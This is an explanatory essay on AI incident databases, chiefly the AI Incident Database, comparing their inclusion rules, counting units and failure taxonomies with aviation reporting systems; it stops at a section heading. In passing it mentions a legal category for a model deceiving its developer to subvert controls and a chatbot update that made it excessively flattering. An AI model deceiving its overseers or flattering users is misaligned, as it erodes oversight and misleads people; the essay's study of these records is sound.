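# How the purpose of an incident database shapes the failure taxonomies built from it

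## How a collection turns failures into categories

An AI incident database is a collection of records of events in which an artificial intelligence system contributed to harm, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or a chatbot giving dangerous advice. Non-profit groups, international bodies, regulators and companies all keep such databases. The practice is new. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, still described "AI incident" as an emerging term in 2024.

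The idea comes largely from aviation. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) introduced the AI Incident Database and argued that commercial flying owes much of its safety to a shared archive of past accidents. He cited an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. His other model was the CVE list, which gives each publicly known software flaw a common reference number.

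People record AI failures for different reasons. An engineer wants to avoid repeating a mistake, a campaigner wants someone held accountable, and a legislator wants to know which problems need a law. Some of the records they use describe harm that hasn't happened yet. A vulnerability is a specific flaw in a product that someone could exploit and that its maker can in principle fix. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, usually before release and within an agreed scope. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some records exist because of a reporting duty, which is a legal obligation to tell an authority about defined events by a deadline.

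People who keep incident records need a failure taxonomy, a set of categories for sorting them. Taxonomies differ considerably between collections, and the obvious explanation is that their makers had different purposes. Following a single failure from the event to the statistics helps show where a purpose could have an effect.

### From a failure to a number

Suppose that a pharmacy chain runs an assistant on its website. A parent asks how much fever medicine to give a small child, the assistant replies with the adult dose, and the child spends a night in hospital. (The case is invented.)

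Someone first has to notice that the assistant was at fault. The parent may blame the medicine or their own measuring. The chain's software may scan conversations only for abusive or forbidden content, so it would miss a polite answer that gives a wrong number. Automated monitoring misses many incidents even at well-equipped firms. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

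Then somebody has to report it. The parent might tell the chain, a doctor, a regulator, a journalist or nobody. How a failure becomes known, its disclosure route, largely determines which collections could record it. If the parent complains only to the chain, the chain may never share the complaint with anyone outside the company.

A report that arrives must meet an inclusion rule to enter the collection. The child's illness is a realised harm, a consequence that a real party suffered. Had the parent checked the label in time, the event would have been a near miss, which would have caused harm had circumstances differed slightly. The assistant's faulty dosage information, before anyone asks about it, is a hazard, a circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database admits alleged harm and near harm. The OECD's definition requires that the event led to harm. The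 European Union's AI Act sets the threshold for companies' legally required reports at death or serious harm to health, and lawyers could dispute whether one night in hospital is serious enough.

A collection's keepers must also choose a counting unit, which is what one record stands for. If the same faulty information misled 300 parents, they could enter one failure, 300 injuries, or one record per newspaper story. Sidhu and colleagues list how to choose the unit among the field's unsolved problems. In McGregor's database, incident number 3 combines 18 reports about the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, and it could count as 18 items, as one, or as one for each aircraft that crashed.

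After that, someone fills in a form. The American aviation database that McGregor used as a model has fields for weather and phase of flight because investigators found those useful. If a form has no field for the version of the assistant's software, the engineer can't search by version, even if the original witness remembered it well. Finally, an analyst assigns each incident a category and someone counts the incidents in each category, often for readers who have seen none of the earlier steps.

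Those steps fit into a short identity:

**recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × probability of being recorded**

Exposure is the number of uses, users or miles in which harm could have occurred. Multiplying it by the harm per use gives the number of harms that occurred. The last term is the fraction of those harms that became records. If people notice half of the harms and report a fifth of those, and the editors accept half of the reports, that fraction is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%. If the editors also combine every ten reports into one record, it drops to 0.5%.

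The identity is true by definition, but it is useful because it shows how little we can learn from a total alone. A collection may double in size because the system has twice as many users, because it is twice as dangerous, or because a journalist has started covering the subject. Even someone who knows the exposure can't tell from the total how often the system fails and how often those failures are reported.

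The recording term can even reverse a ranking. In another invented case, two collections cover the pharmacy assistant over a year and 10 million conversations. The assistant gives harmful doses 40 times per million conversations and leaks private details 10 times per million. One collection draws on news reports, which cover leaks more readily than wrong doses. The other draws on complaints to the chain, which often come from worried parents but seldom from people who do not know that their details have leaked.

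| | Wrong doses | Privacy leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that took place | 400 | 100 |
| Share that reaches the news collection | 1% | 20% |
| Records in the news collection | 4 | 20 |
| Share that reaches the complaints collection | 30% | 10% |
| Records in the complaints collection | 120 | 10 |

A reader of the news collection would conclude that leaks are five times as common as wrong doses, while a reader of the complaints collection would conclude that wrong doses are twelve times as common as leaks. Wrong doses are actually four times as common, so the complaints collection gives the right order but triples the ratio. Both distortions could occur even if neither collection contained clerical errors.

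Better usage figures would not help either reader rank the two failure types. Both arise in the same 10 million conversations, so dividing one count by the other cancels exposure. The ratio of wrong doses to leaks in a collection is therefore the ratio of their harm rates multiplied by the ratio of their recording probabilities. For the news collection, that is 4 × (1% ÷ 20%), or 0.2. Any collection more than four times as likely to record a leak as a wrong dose will contain more leaks, even though wrong doses are more common.

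### What the categories sort by

Somebody had to choose the categories "wrong doses" and "privacy leaks", which the identity takes as given. There are at least four bases for choosing them.

| Basis | Question | Label for the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Why was the system liable to fail? | Nobody had checked the dosage file |
| Mechanism | By what steps did it fail? | The assistant retrieved the adult table and presented it as the child's |
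| Harm | Who suffered what? | Injury to a child's health |
| Legal type | Which legal duty does the event trigger? | A "serious incident" in the EU if the injury is grave enough, and otherwise perhaps none |

Existing AI taxonomies mostly classify failures by cause or by harm. In the survey by Sidhu and colleagues, the causal group includes a scheme called Goals, Methods, and Failures, which labels what a system was for, which techniques it used and which technical fault caused the failure. The fault labels are close to what the table calls mechanism. A causal scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is further from mechanism, with labels for whether a human or an AI acted, whether the act was intentional, and when it happened. The harm group includes a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, which separates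 tangible from intangible harm. A second MIT scheme sorts cases into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

Legal incident categories follow the wording of statutes. Under the EU's AI Act, the category also determines the reporting deadline. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, includes a category for a model that deceives its own developer to subvert controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Such an event can be reportable before anyone has been harmed, so a taxonomy of injuries would not include it.

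Incidents grouped together on one of these bases may be separated on another. A neglected file might injure one customer and overcharge the next, so one cause produces two kinds of harm. An engineer can therefore learn little from a table of harms about what to repair, and a table of causes is of limited use to someone deciding which victims to compensate. Sidhu and colleagues see no great problem with a collection using several taxonomies at once, since each is used to answer a different question. They worry more about conflicting definitions, because definitions determine what companies must do.

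*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), a study of classification in medicine, nursing and the racial laws of apartheid South Africa, is the best-known general account of how people's aims shape their categories. Bowker and Star treat a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some kind of work done. Ideally the boxes follow consistent principles, never overlap and cover everything, but they found no working system that managed all three. They also argue that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They think this is unavoidable and not always bad, but they worry that people stop noticing it. Once a category is printed on a form, nothing prompts the clerk who ticks it or the statistician who adds up the ticks to ask who chose it, or why.

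One of their examples comes from the International Classification of Diseases, the list that health authorities use to code causes of death. English records for 1650 list seven deaths from starvation. By 1930 the international scheme classified an adult's starvation as a misfortune and a child's as a homicide. No examination of the body would reveal this distinction, which rests on a view about who owes food to whom. Anyone who later compared homicide figures between countries was relying on that view, probably without knowing it.

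Bowker and Star also discuss cases that fit nowhere. The disease classification has boxes marked "not elsewhere classified" all through its lower levels and none at the top, so that doubtful cases do not pile up in one place and distort it. AI taxonomies have a similar problem, and their subject changes much faster. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a scheme based on techniques and drawn up before the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) would now put most incidents under "other".

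### Two aviation collections

Aviation shows the effect of a collection's purpose more clearly than most fields, because the United States keeps two collections about the same aircraft and crews. In aviation, an "accident" involves serious damage or injury, and an "incident" is less serious. In McGregor's example, a cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns them. Many aviation incidents are what AI researchers would call near misses.

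The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. Its inclusion rule, set out in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), covers events in the operation of an aircraft that kill or seriously injure anyone, on board or not, or substantially damage the aircraft. The event must occur between the time anyone boards for a flight and the time everyone who boarded has left. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), operators must file a report within ten days of an accident, and investigators can issue subpoenas, enter property and take possession of wreckage. They try to determine one or more "probable causes" and develop recommendations that might prevent a similar accident. Under the same rules, investigations do not aim to assign blame or liability, and the U.S. Code keeps the board's reports out of civil suits for damages. According to the NTSB's (2024)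 guidance on investigations, the board's five members vote on the probable cause, which makes the final category a formal decision.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of an accident that better information sharing might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles Airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone aboard. NASA's *ASRS*, an account of the programme's first 25 years, reports that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same place six weeks earlier. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

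The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to run it from 1976. NASA keeps reporters' identities confidential. The FAA also offers a limited waiver of penalties, reproduced in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the breach was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have sent in a report within ten days.

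Accidents and crimes fall outside this protection. Under the FAA's *Business Rules* for the data, staff forward accident reports to the NTSB instead of processing them. Today, the TWA and United flights would therefore go into different collections, although both crews made much the same mistake.

The categories differ as well. Reynard, the system's director, wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that accident investigators are good at establishing what happened but weaker on why, since accidents are rare, the pilots are often dead and the survivors fear lawsuits. He was arguing for his own programme, but the first two reasons are hard to dispute. His analysts were allowed to telephone the reporter but not to check the story with anyone else, so they had little basis for naming a probable cause and did not name one. They coded factors that enabled or accompanied the event, and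 also "recovery" factors, which explain why it did not end as an accident and are of little use in a file of crashes.

The system cannot show how often events occur. NASA states that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events they describe, and that people sometimes treat them as one. The FAA advises against using them for distributions or trends. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) gives the statistical reason, which is that nobody knows the probability that a given event will produce a report. Departures and flight hours are a good measure of exposure, but the recording term in the identity above is still unknown. For accidents, the reporting duty presumably brings that term close to one, which is why accident rates are informative.

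A collection that is useless for counting incidents can still be very good for discovering them. InvestigateWest, a news organisation, reported that FAA officials told congressional investigators they would not otherwise know about 95% of the incidents in NASA's system and a related one that the airlines run.

### Purpose or source

The two aviation collections differ in both their purpose and who supplies their information. One exists to explain accidents and the other to learn from narrow escapes, and their rules and categories seem to reflect those purposes. But accident investigators can legally compel evidence, while NASA relies on voluntary reports. Perhaps a collection's contents depend much more on who supplies them than on its stated purpose.

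NASA's own figures give this rival explanation some support. Cabin crew accounted for 61 database records in 1997 and 388 in 1998, according to Connell's *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting*. NASA had introduced a reporting form designed for cabin crew, while the programme's purpose had not changed and cabins had not become six times as dangerous. Air traffic controllers file relatively few reports, Connell explains, because they face different disciplinary rules that make the waiver worth less to them. More than a third of the labels that analysts assigned to unsafe events concerned departures from a clearance, regulation or procedure. Pilots have most to gain from a waiver in such events, though the figures cannot show how much of that share is due to the waiver.

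Disease classification offers a parallel. In some countries, the family's funeral director receives a public death certificate, and statisticians receive a separate, anonymous one. Bowker and Star report that where the only certificate is public, a death from syphilis can be recorded as heart failure. Doctors in both places use the same list of diseases, but the cause they record can depend on who will read it.

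The rival explanation is weakened by the fact that purposes often determine the sources. NASA designed the cabin-crew form to get reports from cabin crew, and the FAA gave up running the programme to get franker reports. The supply of reports also can't explain the recovery factors, because analysts add those after a report arrives. Perhaps sources mostly determine which failures are reported and how many, while purpose determines what people do with them afterwards.

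AI collections allow a better test because several of them use the same newspapers for different purposes. If sources determine what a collection contains, these collections should hold similar events in similar proportions, whatever their founders intended. If purpose does, they should differ in which stories they include, what they count as one event and what they call it. The test can also be reversed by comparing collections that share a purpose but use different sources.

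## The AI Incident Database, built for engineers and filled from the news

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. McGregor wanted people about to deploy an AI system to be able to look up what had gone wrong with similar ones. He expected four kinds of user. A product manager designing a recommender for children could find incident 1, in which YouTube Kids suggested unsuitable videos, and write requirements to prevent a repeat. A risk officer at a social network about to add automatic translation could search for "translate" and find the case of a user who was arrested after a "good morning" post was translated as "attack them". An engineer working on self-driving cars could read about an image recognition system in China that mistook a woman's picture on the side of a bus for a jaywalker. Researchers could follow particular kinds of incident over time, such as those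 involving the police.

Three of these four users work inside companies, and none is a victim, a regulator or a journalist. McGregor did foresee one persuasive use, in which an employee who wanted a safety fix could send colleagues a link to a past failure, making it hard for them to claim ignorance.

The database has never had a single official taxonomy because the members of its first sponsor, the Partnership on AI, had too many different purposes to settle on one. The Partnership takes its money from technology companies and divides its board between companies and non-profit groups. In 2018 it considered endorsing a Google dataset and competition meant to reduce bias in image recognition. The endorsement failed because members could not agree on whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people. McGregor concluded that such a body could not promote one view of AI failures,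 so he let outside groups attach their own taxonomies to the same records, each under its own name. The first records had no titles, partly because companies and campaigners would have struggled to agree on the wording.

### Who fills it

By late October 2026, incident numbers on the AI Incident Database home page had reached 1783. At the start of that year, its incidents had more than 5,000 reports attached, most of them news articles. A small non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the project. According to the database's governance page, the Collaborative has three voting board members, McGregor is executive director, and Daniel Atherton is lead editor. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety organisation UL Research Institutes, provides substantial support, including several of the engineers.

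The AI Incident Database is short of money. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) reported more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and a jump in hosting costs that December. He hopes to cover the running costs with sponsorship from companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services, and has begun a one-year trial led by one of them, Trustible. Sponsors' benefits include direct input into the database's development. These companies help clients show that they manage risk, which is different from repairing a model. It is too early to tell whether their input will affect the categories.

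Anyone can submit a report, but the project's leaderboard credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, more than half of the total. The next two entries are "Anonymous", with 156, and Khoa Lam, a former editor, with 93. Atherton's choice of reading therefore has a large effect on what the database contains. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a surprising number from Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explained that he had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and had then worked backwards through the local press. He warned readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs in a country or involves a company.

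Earlier clusters had similar origins. In 2021 Google, Facebook, Amazon, OpenAI, YouTube and Microsoft were among the companies with the most incidents. McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, wrote that this was largely because employees of the Partnership's member organisations had supplied much of the original data. He also noted that most submitters lived in English-speaking countries.

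The number of reports per incident is no better a measure. McGregor originally thought it would indicate public interest, assuming that many people would each submit a few articles. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that a single prolific submitter often supplies most of the articles for an incident. One such submitter told them about searching until new articles no longer added anything or time ran out.

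The database's contents have changed greatly. An early AI Incident Database page shows how annotators classified 100 incidents by intent. They judged 72 to be accidents, four to be deliberate or expected, and the rest unclear. Atherton sorted the 148 incidents from the summer of 2026 by theme, and scams, political influence and sexual imagery account for 64 of them, or 43%. In most of those 64, somebody used a working tool to deceive or abuse other people. The comparison is rough because different people labelled the two sets using different schemes, but the difference is too big for labelling alone to explain. While the stated mission is still to learn from experience and prevent bad outcomes, generative tools reached the public, journalists covered what people did with them, and editors entered the stories. This is good evidence that sources matter more than purpose.

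### What counts as an incident

The inclusion rule covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is implicated. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines "alleged" to mean that editors record what a source claims without investigating it, which is why many incident titles include "reportedly" or "purportedly". "Implicated" means that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system, even if other things contributed. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial, reputational or political, and can result from malfunction or deliberate misuse.

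An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury. If a robot thrashes until a worker cuts the power, editors record a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, they usually don't. This rule keeps the database from filling up with reports of safeguards that worked, but it discards information that an engineer might want. NASA's analysts, by contrast, code what endangered a flight and what saved it with equal care.

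Many submissions describe no event. By 2022 the editors had a backlog of these, including a Chinese "AI prosecutor" that had not yet charged anybody and a demonstration that stickers on a stop sign could fool image recognition. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, created a second category, the "issue", for alleged harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. An issue roughly corresponds to a hazard.

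The editors' main example of an "issue" was a set of at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. None described a specific misidentification. The editors could have argued that the system harmed Palestinians merely by existing, since it affected their privacy and exposed them to discrimination. But some Palestinians might reply that the soldiers would do similar harm without the cameras, in which case the AI system would not count as implicated. Filing the reports as issues kept them in the database without settling the argument. A seemingly technical rule about causes can therefore decide whether a political complaint counts as an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to bring "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards", but the October 2026 guide still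 uses the older word.

The 2022 paper also introduced the "variant", an incident that involves the same system as a known one, with similar causes and harms. If the checkpoint cameras misidentified hundreds of people, editors could list the later cases under the first, since they would not have time to write a full record for each. McGregor and colleagues also hoped to gather large sets of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use as safety tests. But editors can't decide whether two failures share a cause without knowing what caused each one, and press reports seldom give that information. Paeth and colleagues describe crashes of the same car model where the reports contain no technical details that would distinguish one failure from another.

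Some cases are hard to define as a single event. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, because the accusations left families with severe financial burdens and many children went into foster care. Editors recorded the scandal as one incident, number 101, although they could reasonably have recorded a separate incident for each family.

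Other harms are spread across so many people that no individual victim stands out. Incident 348 concerns a claim that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. Perhaps no single viewer suffered a harm a court would recognise, but the recommendations may still have damaged political life. The editors accept such cases but admit that they are among the hardest to analyse or compare.

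These decisions make incidents a very uneven unit for counting. In the summer of 2026, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, which the database recorded as one incident. It recorded two incidents when delivery robots from different companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago two days apart. A simple count of records therefore gives the two crashes twice the weight of the 8,000 bans. The 2026 guide also allows a disinformation campaign to have its own record alongside separate records for the fake videos within it, provided that both are useful and the sources support them. This helps a reader who is looking for a particular video, but a statistician could count the same video twice.

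### One incident, two taxonomies

The database's two main taxonomies are attempts to extract systematic information from press reports. Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) serves the original engineering purpose by labelling a system's aim, techniques and technical fault. GMF annotators copy the relevant passage from the report, explain their reasoning and mark each label as "known" or "potential", so that later editors can upgrade or downgrade it.

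The harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is for people who want to understand and track harm. It distinguishes tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which usually cannot be observed directly and often depends on social norms. Annotators also record whether the harm occurred, nearly occurred or might occur later.

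The table applies both schemes to three incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that the database itself used the "distributional bias" label for the chatbot. The other entries are what the schemes' definitions seem to imply.

| Incident | GMF | CSET |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot makes offensive remarks about minority groups | "Distributional bias", roughly a skew in the data it learned from | Intangible harm |
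| A Tesla on Autopilot hits a parked fire truck and a woman dies | A failure to detect the truck, "potential" until someone investigates | Tangible harm: a death |
| Somebody makes fake nude images of schoolgirls and passes them around | Outside the scheme, since the image tool did what its user wanted | Intangible harm, such as a violation of the girls' rights |

Neither scheme can replace the other. An engineer who read only the CSET labels would learn that the crash killed someone but nothing about the detection fault. A campaigner would find nothing about the schoolgirls in GMF, because it covers failures of technology and the tool had not failed. Paeth and colleagues say that annotators need not apply GMF to deepfakes, or to social harms without a technical fault. That is reasonable for a specialised taxonomy, but such cases now make up a large part of the collection. An engineer who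 used GMF statistics to describe the whole database would miss most of the scams and the sexual abuse.

CSET's difficulties come from vagueness about harm. Its researchers repeatedly revised their definitions and questions to make annotators agree more often, but differences remained, partly because people bring their own cultural and personal experience to the task. With intangible harm, annotators often can't tell whether it definitely happened or only might have. Even with the simpler first edition of the taxonomy, annotators could not say whether 44 of the 100 incidents on that early page had caused harm or narrowly avoided it.

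CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* advises users to adapt its general framework to their interests and to the limitations of their source. The version CSET applied to the database is one such adaptation. CSET deliberately took account of both purpose and source when it wrote the categories, which partly settles the dispute over which of the two shaped them.

Few incidents have either set of labels. In 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents, of which 188 (about a quarter) had GMF labels and 214 (somewhat more than a quarter) had CSET labels. The collection has since more than doubled, so annotators would have had to label roughly 250 more incidents by October 2026 to keep GMF's share at a quarter. CSET meant its work to illustrate what annotation could do, and never promised to label every incident.

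The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) gives preference to new taxonomies that somebody has already applied to all the relevant incidents and will keep applying. It also requires neutral categories that describe events without blaming anyone. A taxonomy that sorted incidents by who was at fault would presumably break this rule, although every record has fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the people harmed.

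### Labels from a language model

One solution to the shortage of annotators is to automate annotation. The AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, uses a language model to classify every incident from the database's reports under five schemes. These include MIT's own three schemes, for cause, domain and subdomain, and one for the risk level that the system would have under the EU's AI Act.

The fifth, MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, rates the severity of each incident on a five-level scale, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 types of harm. Ten types come from CSET. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (broadly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The additions suit a collection that now receives many stories about distressing chatbot conversations, fabricated political videos and sexual images of schoolchildren. A designer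 with the same purpose might not have thought of them in 2020. The scale misses harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses, because it rates one incident at a time.

How far can anyone trust the labels? MIT tested the method on ten incidents in a pilot study, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two people with backgrounds in AI research rated the incidents separately and then agreed on a joint answer, with which MIT compared the answers of eight language models. For scales with an order, such as severity, it used a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

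**kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)**

Each disagreement is weighted by the square of the number of levels between the two ratings, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two humans scored 0.31 on severity, which means their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would have produced. They agreed more on the EU risk levels, scoring 0.56.

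Several models agreed with the joint severity ratings at least as well as the humans had agreed with each other, but the humans had agreed little. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models initially did worse than chance. MIT then clarified the instructions, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the human level on all five schemes. But MIT had refined the instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the final test, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new cases. It plans a larger study with a separate set of incidents. The pilot covered ten types of harm, presumably the original ten, so it offers little evidence about the three new ones.

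A language model can cover the incidents that people don't have time to review, but it can't add facts that the journalist left out. The human reviewers couldn't either, because MIT told them to rely only on the reports. MIT gave incomplete reports as one reason for their disagreements. The 2026 *World Disasters Report* and *Time* magazine have nevertheless used the tracker's results to describe trends in AI incidents.

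### Accountability or causes

Richards and colleagues downloaded the database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They agree with several earlier researchers that news stories rarely contain enough technical detail to help a developer avoid repeating a mistake, and they think people should use the database for something else.

The editors had tried to fix this by tagging official responses from the companies involved, starting at the beginning of 2023, which they hoped would explain what had gone wrong. Richards and colleagues found the tag on 163 reports, covering 48 incidents. Only five were public statements volunteered by a developer or deployer, which was what the editors had originally wanted. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Another was a report from a company whose security robot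 had run into a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies promised to learn from the events but did not say what they had learned or what they would change.

Most of the other tagged reports quoted a spokesperson whom a journalist or regulator had contacted, or described how parents, victims and politicians had reacted. These reports are useless to an engineer, but Richards and colleagues find them the most interesting part of the collection because they show who demanded an answer after a failure and who got one.

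Their best example is a New Jersey high school where fake nude images of pupils circulated. The reports describe how parents organised, how the police struggled because nobody could produce the images, and how one pupil and her mother lobbied for new laws. The researchers also found that knowing who was responsible did not seem to make a response more likely. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, were 9.4% of the total and 29% of those with a response.

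I would be wary of those percentages if they were the whole argument.

Twenty-nine per cent of 48 is only about 14 incidents, and the tag mixes company statements with public reactions. When nobody knows who made a deepfake, any "response" must come from someone other than its maker. Missing responses are also hard to interpret. Richards and colleagues treat silence after a wrongful arrest as a sign that society has let the harm pass, but the submitter may equally have stopped looking before the follow-up story appeared. Their case studies are more convincing, because detailed coverage of one event can show how people argued over responsibility even if the event is not typical.

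Accountability was never the database's main purpose, and its taxonomy policy forbids categories that assign blame. If Richards and colleagues are right that its value lies in accountability, relying on news reports has changed what the database is useful for. Journalists ask who was responsible, who was harmed and how the company responded, but seldom which version of the system was involved.

Ezell and colleagues describe what an investigator would need instead. They write about AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a browser or an email account, and they look for three kinds of cause. System factors include the training data and the developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and any malicious text the agent encounters. The third kind, which they call cognitive errors, covers observable mistakes in handling information or choosing and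 carrying out an action, such as overlooking an error message. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs logs of the agent's inputs, reasoning and actions, documentation of the exact version involved, and details of the tools it used.

The AI Incident Database does not systematically collect any of this. As Ezell and colleagues show with the offensive chatbot, the label "distributional bias" may be correct, but it leaves out whether the trouble came, for instance, from the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training. A developer would need to know that before changing anything. The evidence can also disappear quickly. In 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, so those records could easily be gone by the time a newspaper story appeared two months after an event.

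Paeth and colleagues reply that some facts are lost for good, and that even companies with a legal duty to report would not know everything about their own systems. Nor can anyone observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. They argue that aviation and computer security keep incident records despite similar doubts, so editors of AI incidents should keep recording them and note their uncertainty, as GMF does with its "known" and "potential" labels. An example from Ezell and colleagues supports the point about companies. When an update made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, OpenAI had full access to the system but could say only that certain training changes "may have played a part".

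The reply justifies keeping the records, but it doesn't make them a good guide to causes. Although aviation investigators also face uncertainty, they start by examining the wreckage, while the database's annotators start from news stories. A "potential" label is an honest description of one incident, but a table that adds up hundreds of them mostly shows what annotators tend to suspect when they read the news.

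Under the same rules, the database holds better evidence where better sources exist. Incident 1777 concerns a fatal crash in Ruijin, China, and its source reproduces an official investigation. The driver switched on the assistance system and took both hands off the wheel at 3:59:34 a.m., and at about 4 a.m. the car hit a broken-down truck in its lane. For incident 1782, an attack on South Korean financial firms, the security company CrowdStrike had found the attackers' AI session histories on an exposed server. Such records are much closer to what McGregor had in mind in 2020, but they depend on someone having the power or luck to obtain the evidence.

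McGregor had expected companies and governments to supply such evidence. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that this has not happened as he hoped, and he blames the law more than indifference. A company that writes a frank account of how its product hurt someone may have to give that account to the victim's lawyers. He now advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. Engineers at those companies would then get the causal detail he originally wanted for them. Unless the companies also shared that detail, engineers elsewhere would still have to rely on news reports.

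## Two collections for public accountability and for policymakers, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor

Two other collections rely on the same kind of press coverage as the AI Incident Database but serve different readers. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository is a British non-profit project for people who want to hold the makers and users of AI to account. The OECD built its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor to give governments evidence for policy. Since all three collections depend mainly on journalists, any large differences between them are hard to attribute to their sources.

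### From reputational risk to transparency

Charlie Pownall started AIAAIC in June 2019. The OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, a page in its catalogue of AI tools, describes the original version as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. Someone studying those risks needs to know what turns the public against a company, whether or not anyone was hurt.

Two years later AIAAIC was campaigning for openness. In *Getting to grips with AI black boxes* (2021), an Influence article for public relations professionals, it argued that people should know when an algorithm is assessing or nudging them, and should understand how it works. At the time, the repository listed more than 700 "negative events". Its users included regulators, campaign groups and several multinationals. People were still using it to draw up crisis plans, so its original audience had evidently stayed. *AI Risk Ontologies for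 the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository held more than 2,200 incidents by October 2026.

AIAAIC's focus on public accountability probably explains its odd definition of an incident. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, quote it as a sudden event that "becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The definition does not mention harm to people, and it excludes injuries that never become public. The AI Incident Database also misses such injuries, but only because nobody reports them.

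*When Artificial Intelligence Fails* (Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago, 2023) sets out three other kinds of AIAAIC entry. A "system" entry describes a product and how its owner governs it. An "issue" is a concern someone has raised publicly without evidence of an incident or a recognised harm. A "data" entry covers a dataset with a known defect, such as bias or intrusiveness. All three kinds of entry can exist without a particular event.

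AIAAIC's campaign for openness shows in its submission form. *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* invites cases of demonstrable harm, and also cases in which secrecy about a system, "actual or perceived", seems to have contributed to a backlash. If a council refuses to explain how its software ranks applicants for housing and the local papers report it, the case could qualify before anyone has shown that the ranking is unfair. However, Rodrigues and colleagues learned that the editors look for coverage in trusted mainstream outlets such as Reuters or the Financial Times, and that coverage in the technical press alone is not enough. An obscure fault that interests only engineers is therefore unlikely to be included.

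Agarwal and Nene compared the public fields of AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database in May 2024 and found only six in common: identifier, title, description, date, developer and deployer. AIAAIC had fields for transparency and for what triggered the media coverage. Unlike the AI Incident Database, it had no field for the people harmed. This is surprising in a collection meant for accountability, but it fits AIAAIC's origin as a study of organisations in trouble.

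### What a controversy lets in

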